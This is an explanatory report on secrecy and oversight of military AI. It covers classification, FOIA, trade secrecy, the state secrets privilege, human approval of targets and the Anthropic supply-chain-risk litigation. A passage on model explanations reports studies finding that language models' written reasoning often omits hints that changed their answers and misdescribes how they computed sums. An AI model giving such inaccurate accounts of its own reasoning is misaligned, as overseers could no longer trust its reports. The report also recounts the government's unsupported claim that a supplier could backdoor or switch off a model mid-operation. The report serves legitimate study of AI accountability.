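The classifying official should choose a date or event that ends the secrecy, such as the end of an operation. If the official cannot, they must set a period of 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. At 25 years, records of permanent historical value are generally declassified automatically, even if nobody has reviewed them.

Agency heads can exempt specific information from the 25-year deadline for declassification. One exemption covers information whose release would impair "state-of-the-art technology within a U.S. weapon system". Few AI models from 2026 are likely to be state of the art in 2051, so officials may struggle to justify this exemption for the software itself. Most exempted records are declassified at 50 years. The identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer,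 and an appeals panel can approve some exemptions beyond 75 years.

In the invented case of the major who lowered a targeting threshold from 90 to 70, a record classified in 2026 would normally stay secret until 2036, or until 2051 if the official who classified it chose the longer period. But the public might never see it. If archivists decide that a series of records has no permanent historical value, any secrecy beyond 25 years lasts until the agency destroys them. Routine software logs could easily be judged to have no such value.

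### The ban on hiding mistakes

The order bans officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's purpose, so a challenger would need evidence of why the official acted. A report on an unlawful strike may also identify an informant, for example, and an official can properly classify that part even if the whole report is embarrassing.

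People with authorised access can challenge a classification marking inside their agency, and the order protects them from retribution. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify information, though the agency can appeal to the President. Outsiders can ask for a "mandatory declassification review" of a specific document and eventually appeal to the interagency panel, whose rulings only the President can overturn.

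The panel is slow. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026. More than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline, so many of the people appealing had never received a first decision. The office has introduced procedures to send such cases back to agencies and track them.

### Special access programmes

Special access programmes give some information more protection than its classification level normally provides. A person needs approval for the particular programme as well as a clearance. Under the executive order, the Defense Secretary can create such a programme after finding that the threat to specific information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal rules cannot deal with it.

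A separate statute generally requires the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees 30 days before a programme starts, and to report on such programmes each year. The Secretary can waive any part of the reporting that would harm national security. The withheld information then goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four panels, eight people in all. If the Pentagon placed targeting software in a programme with such a waiver, other members could vote on the programme's budget without knowing what the software did.

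### Which parts of an AI system attract secrecy

The order applies to information, so a reviewer told that "the system is classified" should ask which parts are. The reasons for secrecy differ from part to part, and they weaken at different times.

| Part | What it could tell an adversary | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which sensors, intercepts or informants supplied it | When the source is no longer in use or at risk |
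| Confidence thresholds | How to avoid being flagged | When engineers change the threshold or replace the model |
| Error rates | Where the software fails, for example in snow | When engineers fix the fault |
| Test results | Which conditions and countermeasures the testers tried | When the military retires the version they tested |
| Logs | Where a unit was looking, and when | After the operation, unless the log exposes a source |
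| Fact of use | That a capability exists | When officials acknowledge it |

Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that meets the test for secrecy. For example, a list of training sessions and a list of software licences might each be harmless, but together they could show which unit is about to receive a new targeting tool.

### The Pentagon's AI classification pilot

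The Pentagon is trying to use AI to manage classification. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial to begin within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) linked the effort to the department's growing volume of classified material.

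In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction", including incorrect markings that keep data confined to separate offices. He also says these procedures delay the release of important information, which erodes public trust. An Air Force notice from August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

Harper and other critics of official secrecy make similar complaints. Software could help by finding cases where two offices mark the same fact differently, or by separating one secret paragraph from an otherwise releasable report. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that AI could reduce mislabelling but could also make mistakes faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together something sensitive from many individually harmless releases.

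A model trained on past markings could also learn to over-classify, because past officials did. Under the current order, an official must also be able to describe the expected damage, so ACME may recommend a marking but cannot lawfully make an original classification decision alone. A reviewer should ask how often officials reject its recommendations and whether anyone records why. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the trial would use.

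### A freedom of information request, step by step

A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) can go through five steps.

1. The requester describes the records well enough for staff to find them. "Every amendment to this agreement since July 2025" is much better than "records about AI targeting".
2. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, and usually up to 10 more in unusual circumstances, such as when it must consult another agency. This deadline is for the decision, and the records can come later.
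3. A requester who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which has 20 working days to answer.
4. If the agency refuses again or misses its deadline, the requester can sue in a federal district court.
5. The agency must justify what it withheld, usually with sworn statements and an index of the documents. The judge decides the matter afresh and may inspect the records in private.

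The process often takes much longer than these deadlines. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press calls the Pentagon's recent FOIA performance "abysmal", and The Intercept had to sue to get the AI agreements it published in 2026.

Four of the law's nine exemptions matter most for military AI.

| Exemption | AI example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1: classified information | A threshold marked Secret | The classification must be proper under the executive order |
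| 3: information that another statute protects | Some technical data under export controls, or a company's proposal for five years | The record must fit the other statute |
| 4: trade secrets and confidential commercial information | A supplier's training method | The company must actually keep the information private |
| 5: internal deliberations, among other privileged material | A memo advising a lower threshold | It generally does not cover the final decision, and this protection ends after 25 years |

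An agency cannot withhold a whole document because one paragraph is exempt if staff can reasonably separate the rest. Before releasing a company's information, the agency generally notifies the company, which can object or sue to stop the release.

An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, if the answer would reveal a secret. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. It keeps a requester from learning whether there is anything to review, which is the first thing a reviewer needs to know. If a reporter asks for tests of facial recognition software on armed drones, for example, a Glomar response leaves the reporter unable to tell whether the tests are secret, nobody ran any, or the software does not exist.

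Public statements by officials can defeat a Glomar response. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because officials including the President had already discussed the agency's connection to the strikes. The CIA then admitted having records but still withheld nearly all of them, and the courts upheld the withholding.

That case is fairly typical of how judges handle secrecy. In 1974, Congress gave judges explicit power to inspect classified records, after the Supreme Court had ruled that they could not question a classification marking. Judges can demand a better explanation or order the release of a misclassified page. But they give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements about the likely harm from release, and rarely reject them.

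### Withholding unclassified records

The Pentagon also has a large amount of "controlled unclassified information", which staff must protect although it is not secret enough to classify. This label alone does not justify refusing a FOIA request. A coalition of campaign groups and news organisations pointed out in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026) that the executive order that created the label says it has no bearing on disclosure laws.

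In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to change this. Its draft text, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, would let the Secretary exempt such information in writing if it would reveal vulnerabilities that would probably cause significant disruption or damage if exploited. The Secretary would also have to find that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm to the department. State and local governments that received the information could not release it either.

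The coalition warns that the change could hide military housing safety reports and contractors' performance reviews. The requirement of a serious vulnerability should keep many of those records public. But a targeting program's error rate could easily meet that requirement, since it describes a weakness. The coalition's stronger objection is that the Secretary would weigh the public interest and the courts would lose much of their role. The defence authorisation bill for 2027, the likely place for such a change, was still before Congress in early December.

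### Trade secrecy

A security clearance does not give anyone access to a company's proprietary information. Companies keep training data, source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret from competitors and often from customers.

Under the Pentagon's standard contract terms, the government's rights to technical data and specially developed software depend largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it can generally use and share the results freely. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial software, the government usually accepts the company's ordinary licence.

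Suppose a cleared auditor wants to know why software gave a clinic a score of 74. The Pentagon can provide the classified log, but the supplier has kept the training data and licensed only the finished model. Even if the auditor has a right to inspect the supplier's records, they may be unable to show the data to an outside expert who could explain it, because a federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

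A congressional committee is in a better position, because trade secrecy is not a legal defence against a congressional subpoena. But the committee must first learn that the supplier has the data, and then be willing to fight for it.

Control of data can matter even when no competitor would want the data. A non-profit contractor managed the Pentagon's raw test data until Hegseth's 2025 reorganisation ended contractor support for the testing office. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which cites GAO, the loss of access hampered the office's staff for about two months, even though they were government employees with a legitimate need for the data.

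Congress has struggled for years with the military's access to companies' technical data, mostly over repairs. Lawmakers dropped most of the "right to repair" language from the 2026 defence act after industry raised intellectual property concerns, Defense Daily reported. The Senate's bill for 2027 would instead make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary. This requirement would help with AI if it applied to test records and software documentation as well as repair manuals.

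### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit on the ground that disclosure would harm national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds*, began after an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948 during a test of secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued and asked for the accident report.

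The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1953 without looking at the report. Under its decision, the department head must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that disclosure would risk exposing such secrets, no need is great enough to overcome the privilege.

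The Air Force later declassified the report, and a victim's daughter found it in 2000. It described maintenance failures and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the government might originally have meant to protect details of the bomber itself. Even if it did, the case shows the danger of accepting a secrecy claim without reading the document.

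A classification marking applies to a document wherever it goes, but a judge can still read the document and sometimes rely on it. The privilege, by contrast, arises only in a lawsuit and removes the evidence from the case. The case can continue if the remaining evidence is enough. A court may dismiss it if the secret evidence is essential to the claim or to a valid defence, or if a trial would risk exposing the secret.

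The privilege can protect contractors too. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a company accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to places where they were tortured. The privilege can also hurt contractors, as it did in a 2011 dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court granted relief to neither the Pentagon nor the two contractors, because secrecy prevented a court from deciding the contractors' defence.

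The Supreme Court strengthened the privilege in two rulings in March 2022. In one, *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantanamo prisoner wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret site in Poland. The site's location had been widely reported, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that Poland hosted it. The Supreme Court still upheld the government's claim, because testimony from CIA insiders would amount to official confirmation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, arguing that courts should not pretend not to know what everyone knows.

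In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute lets judges examine secret evidence privately in some cases, and a lower court had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it did not decide whether the government's evidence was privileged or whether the case should end.

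In a lawsuit over the clinic strike, these rulings would allow the Defense Secretary to claim the privilege to stop the major or the supplier from confirming the threshold of 70, even if a newspaper had already published it.

### How secrecy narrows legislative review

Members of Congress have access to classified information through their office and need no security clearance, but they generally see only what the executive and the committees think they need. Their aides need clearances, and most aides in members' own offices lack the access required for the most restricted programmes. A member may have to read a technical report in a secure room and leave any notes there, without being able to ask an independent engineer what the error rates mean.

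Congress has some power to make classified information public. Its two intelligence committees can vote to release it, and if the President objects, the full chamber can decide. Members also have constitutional immunity for what they say in debate, although their chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. Both routes are politically risky, and members almost never use them.

Officials can also cut off access for people who already have clearance. In September 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had taken decades of classified documents off its secret network, including an orders book in which commanders had objected to extending deployments for the Iran war. Harper calls this retaliation in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Iran war is unpopular. Hegseth thinks more secrecy will help*. The removal came days after the objections became public, which suggests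 retaliation but does not prove it. Whatever the motive, many people with the right clearance could no longer read the documents.

Britain gives much of this work to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. They can see highly classified material, but a minister can withhold some information from them, and the Prime Minister can remove passages from their reports on national security grounds. The committee completed a report on Russia in March 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election and a delay in government clearance.

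The committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies. When it examined a 2015 British drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, it studied the intelligence about the threat he posed. The government withheld some of the papers that ministers had considered, and the committee criticised this in its 2017 report. The Commons Defence Committee oversees the armed forces more broadly but has no comparable statutory access to secrets. If the British army bought software to propose targets, the Defence Committee would have the clearest authority over the purchase but the weaker right to see the classified tests.

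US committees have stronger powers to compel evidence and publish it than the British committee. But in both countries, only a few legislators are likely to see the most sensitive details of a military AI system.

### Whether performance data help an adversary

The argument for keeping performance data secret is serious. Suppose tests show that a program finds 95% of missile launchers in open desert but only 40% of those under a certain kind of netting. An enemy who read the results would buy that netting. Publishing the features that raise a score and the threshold for identifying a target would help the enemy even more. It could adjust its vehicles to score just below the threshold, or build cheap decoys that score above it so that the army wastes missiles on them.

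Pentagon officials now make a broader version of this argument. On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's operational testing office removed links to 25 years of its public annual reports. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts, so a report that was safe to publish in 2005 might reveal more today.

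But the argument is weak for the old reports. On 17 August, the watchdog group POGO found that many of the files were still available on the same website to anyone who knew the address, and it published copies. Adversaries had also had years to download them. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report with no other restrictions, and a separate law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded the reports' return in a letter from Warren's office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill from December, includes a section on the "availability of annual reports" from the office.

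For decades the office published summaries for the public and kept sensitive details in classified versions. A similar division should work for AI.

| The public could see | Only cleared reviewers would see |
|---|---|
| That the military uses the system, and for what kind of task | Which units use it, where and when |
| Who tested it, when, and whether it met its requirements | Results by terrain, weather and type of disguise |
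| The overall share of flagged sites that proved to be civilian | Error rates for each kind of building |
| How often the threshold changed, and the rank of whoever approved it | The thresholds themselves |
| Total proposals, approvals and rejections, after a campaign | The log for each proposal |

The rate of false alarms on civilian sites is the most useful of these figures to the public. The overall rate does not show which military targets the software misses, which is what an enemy who wants to hide needs to know. A breakdown by type of site could be dangerous, however, because if it showed that the software almost never flagged clinics, an enemy might move a command post into one.

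Some facts in the left-hand column will still need to be kept secret temporarily. If an enemy does not know that the army can recognise launchers automatically, the army could lose an advantage just by announcing that the software exists. But that reason mostly disappears once officials have described the software at a press conference or the supplier has advertised it. There is even less reason to withhold the date of a test or whether the software passed.

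## Justifications: the reasons given and whether anyone can test them

A committee with security clearance may have the contract, the log and the test results and still be unable to review a decision, because nobody can check the reason officials give for it. If an official says only that a strike "was necessary for national security", no document could show that the statement is false, so the committee must decide whether to take the official's word for it.

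A justification consists of the reasons officials give for a decision, whether recorded at the time or supplied afterwards. Reviewers can test it if some record could contradict it. For example, anyone with access to the footage can check the claim that "Drone footage from 3 May showed armed men entering the building".

Five practices make a justification hard to test, even when no rule prevents review.

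| What officials offer | The record that would test it |
|---|---|
| "National security requires it" | The written finding that names the danger, the risk assessment behind it and the alternatives considered |
| "Our lawyers approved it" | The legal opinion, its date and the facts the lawyers assumed |
| "A human approved it" | The time spent on each proposal, what the person could see and how often people said no |
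| "The system identified it" | The input data, model version, threshold and error rate, plus any independent evidence |
| A reason supplied after the event | Dated documents from before the decision |

### National security and unpublished legal opinions

Most reasons for leaving details out of a public statement do not apply in a closed session with cleared reviewers. A committee should use that session to ask what the danger was, who assessed it and what else they considered. If the answer is as vague in private as in public, either no fuller reason exists or officials do not want the committee to have it.

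The conclusion of an unpublished legal opinion depends on facts that outsiders cannot see. Suppose military lawyers decide that an army may use targeting software provided an analyst checks each proposal against a second source. Three weeks into a campaign, the analysts are too busy and stop checking. The ministry can still say truthfully that its lawyers approved the software, and only someone who has read the opinion will know that it no longer covers what the army is doing. If the supplier's contract permits "any lawful use", such an opinion may be the only limit on how the army uses the product.

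In 2010, US Justice Department lawyers wrote a memo on whether the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen. A drone strike killed him in September 2011. Officials publicly defended the legality of such strikes but refused to release the memo. In 2014, a federal appeals court ordered them to release a redacted version, reasoning that the government had already disclosed much of its legal analysis.

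Governments argue that if outsiders can read legal advice, lawyers will write less candidly and officials will ask for less of it. This is a good argument for protecting drafts and advice that nobody followed, but it is less convincing for an opinion that officials cite as their authority to act. Even if the text stays secret, a committee can ask for the opinion's date, the question the lawyers answered and the facts they assumed.

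### What human approval proves

Hegseth told senators that humans make the decisions, and Fox News reported that the US military said the same about its AI tools in the Iran conflict. Even if that is true, a person's approval shows only that they accepted a proposal, not that they had a realistic chance of noticing a mistake.

A committee that knows the number of approvals and the number of staff can estimate how carefully anyone could have checked each target, without seeing the targets themselves. If software proposes 200 buildings a week, one officer who spends 20 seconds on each will finish in about 67 minutes. At 15 minutes each, the same list takes 50 hours.

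Analysts may have spent hours on a target before it reached the officer, so a short final check does not prove carelessness, and the log needs to cover the analysts' work as well as the officer's. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. Airport security tests whether screeners are checking by having X-ray software occasionally insert a fake weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. An army could similarly put known mistakes into a target list during an exercise and count how many its officers reject.

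### Lavender and the Israeli reply

The best-known claims about cursory approval come from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had used AI to generate targets.

The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man. According to the article, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

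The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It told the *Guardian* that the tool was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

The two accounts differ partly because the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. A rule that analysts must check each target does not show that they did so. The officers' accounts carry some weight because there were six officers and some described their own conduct unfavourably. But because the officers are anonymous, outsiders cannot establish which units they served in or whether 20 seconds was typical.

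One part of the denial now looks weaker. Shortly after Abraham's article, the *Guardian* reported on a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He explained that his team used machine learning to find members of armed groups by starting with known members, looking for people with similar features, ranking the results and choosing a threshold. He said the team had used the method in the 2021 fighting in Gaza and that humans still made the decisions. So the military had a tool that predicted membership, at least in 2021, but the talk does not show how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

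In August 2025, the same three outlets reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they don't show Lavender's error rate, because many people died in strikes that didn't involve Lavender or as bystanders in strikes aimed at someone else.

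No public log, audit or court ruling appears to have confirmed or refuted either the 20-second figure or the 10% error rate. The approval log would be enough to check the 20-second figure. Testing the error rate would require the original sample and a record of who checked the names and what they counted as an error. For example, a man who had left Hamas years earlier could count as a correct match or a serious mistake.

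### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is good reason to doubt it. In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it with a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians and then had to classify one of them from memory. A robot then gave them advice, which was random, though they did not know this. They could change their minds before deciding whether to fire.

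The experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their choice 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about half the time, so the advice removed most of their advantage over guessing.

These participants were not trained soldiers and could not look at the image again. An analyst who has time to replay the footage should do better. But an analyst who has 20 seconds per target may be working in conditions similar to those in the laboratory.

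In a 2024 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst and some with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The result suggests that a short introductory course could be worse for an army than none, because officers might learn just enough to become overconfident in the software.

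Published experiments rarely involve serving targeting staff, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how large the effect is in a real operations room. The experiments do show that having a human present is poor evidence that decisions are effectively checked. An army that thinks its officers are different can measure their performance and show the results to a reviewer with security clearance.

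Complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust in automated systems, especially among less experienced staff, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti. The review covered 35 studies of automation bias, mostly in civilian work such as medicine.

### When the system's output is the reason

If an officer tells a committee that a building was a target because the software ranked it highly, the reason is circular, because the committee is asking whether the ranking was right. To check that, it needs evidence that does not come from the software, such as a witness or footage, or the system's error rate on similar buildings.

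Language models complicate this, because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any output. Suppose one writes that the clinic in the earlier example scored 74 because it had a large antenna and unusual traffic at night. An analyst can check both claims, but the explanation still may not describe how the model arrived at 74.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers traced how the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school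 method of carrying the one.

These models are all old now, and written reasoning can be informative. The research group METR found in 2025 that when a model could not solve a problem without working through it in writing, the writing usually revealed what the model was relying on. An explanation produced after a quick answer deserves much less confidence.

If the army kept the right records, an engineer can run a better test by loading the same version of the model with the same data, removing the antenna from the data and running the model again. If the score stays at 74, the antenna made no difference on its own, even if the explanation listed it as a reason. The engineer can then do the same with the night traffic. This test works for any software, including systems that produce no explanation, but it is impossible if someone has replaced the model or deleted the inputs.

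### Reasons supplied after the event

People often have an innocent explanation for writing down their reasons late, such as an attack that left no time. But by then they know how the decision turned out, and may choose the reason that best fits the outcome.

Since a Supreme Court decision in 1943, US courts have generally judged an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. This rule applies to many Pentagon decisions about contractors. It is of little use for targeting decisions, because the main statute on judicial review of agencies excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war".

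Reviewers outside the courts can still apply the same idea by asking which documents existed before the decision and comparing them with what officials say now.

### Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk

The dispute over the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" terms led to an unusually public test of a national security justification. The facts below come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

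The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the company's terms already limited use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude, saying Claude was essential to national security.

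Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and called the people there "Leftwing nut jobs". Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that the company had "delivered a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in March that, taken literally, this meant a company with a Claude chatbot for its customers could not be a defence contractor.

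Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the formal reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

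Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One went to Judge Rita Lin in California. The other had to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

On 26 March, Lin blocked the designation before her, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. In a separate order, Lin (2026) said that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers. Michael called the decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

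The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In the reasoning quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

### The government's argument

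The Pentagon's case does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. A buyer can take a missile apart to inspect it, but nobody can inspect a large AI model that way. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers at a July hearing called such models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware. The buyer therefore has to trust the company that trains the model, including each new version.

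An Anthropic executive had also given the Pentagon a reason for doubt by asking a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether the software would keep working. A commander in the middle of an operation cannot easily replace a model, so even a small chance that it will stop working could be unacceptable.

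Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that judges should give more weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

### The August judgment

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the Pentagon had broken the statute, denied the company a fair chance to respond and punished it for protected speech. She called the sweeping measures "illegal and baseless".

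She checked the stated reason against the Pentagon's own file and found little to support it. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The file contained no technical account of how a backdoor might work and no explanation of why the Pentagon's own testing of each new model would miss hidden changes. By the summer, the government had retreated from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

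The statute also required the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth's letter repeated that wording, but neither Michael's memo nor the notices to Congress described any alternative officials had considered. Ending the contract would have been an obvious alternative.

The only remaining justification was a loss of trust, and Lin did not think the events fit a real one. The contract limits had been in place for two years, and no one had called them a security risk. Just before treating Claude as dangerous, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential. Michael was still close to a deal the day after the designation, and agencies later worked with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic.

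After the ruling, Michael wrote that "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. His statement had a legal basis because the second designation was still in force.

### The appeals court's answer

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The statute before Lin concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the second law, from 2018, covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

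The judges ruled against Anthropic even though it cannot reach installed models. The company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the judges said the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". They also concluded that Hegseth had excluded the company because it rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now make a contractor a security risk.

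| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |
| Position in early December | Still set aside, but open to appeal | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by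 early December.

The majority may be right about the wording of the 2018 law, but its reading leaves much less to test than Lin's. If motive does not matter and any supplier that trains a model can "manipulate" it, almost nothing in the Pentagon's file could show that its reason was false. Lin asked whether officials believed what they wrote, which a reviewer could check against the file.

### Why the public posts were decisive

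Judges usually see an agency's reasons only as its lawyers present them. Lin also had two posts that the President and Hegseth had published before the formal process began. The posts mentioned arrogance, ideology and "corporate virtue-signaling", but not backdoors. Their timing mattered as much as their tone, because Michael's memo could hardly have been the basis for decisions announced three days earlier. An early Lawfare analysis had predicted that Hegseth's own statements might lose the government its case.

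Such statements do not always persuade courts. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's travel ban on national security grounds despite his earlier remarks about Muslims. A year later it rejected his administration's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, after documents showed that officials had decided first and looked for a reason later. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that courts should reconcile the two cases by deferring to officials' expertise but not to a pretext. The D.C. Circuit had the same posts before it as Lin did and still found that the contract dispute was the real cause.

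A secret targeting decision, such as lowering a threshold from 90 to 70, would rarely produce comparable evidence. Officials don't explain such decisions on social media. Anthropic knew within hours about the decision it went on to challenge, could show what it stood to lose and could pay for two lawsuits. The family of someone killed at the clinic may never learn that software proposed the strike. If they did sue, they would probably get no administrative file like the one Lin examined, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege over any other evidence.

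The nearest equivalent to Hegseth's post would be a chat message in which the major told an analyst that headquarters wanted more targets. If the major later told investigators that new intelligence had justified the lower threshold, that message might be the only evidence against his account. Investigators would need to know it existed and obtain it before anyone deleted it.

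## Liability rules: who can be sued for harm from military AI

Suing is usually the only way a private person can force an army to hand over a message like the major's. In a US civil case, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. If the case goes to trial, a judge or jury makes a public finding about who was at fault. An injured person can sue without first persuading a committee chair or a reporter to take an interest.

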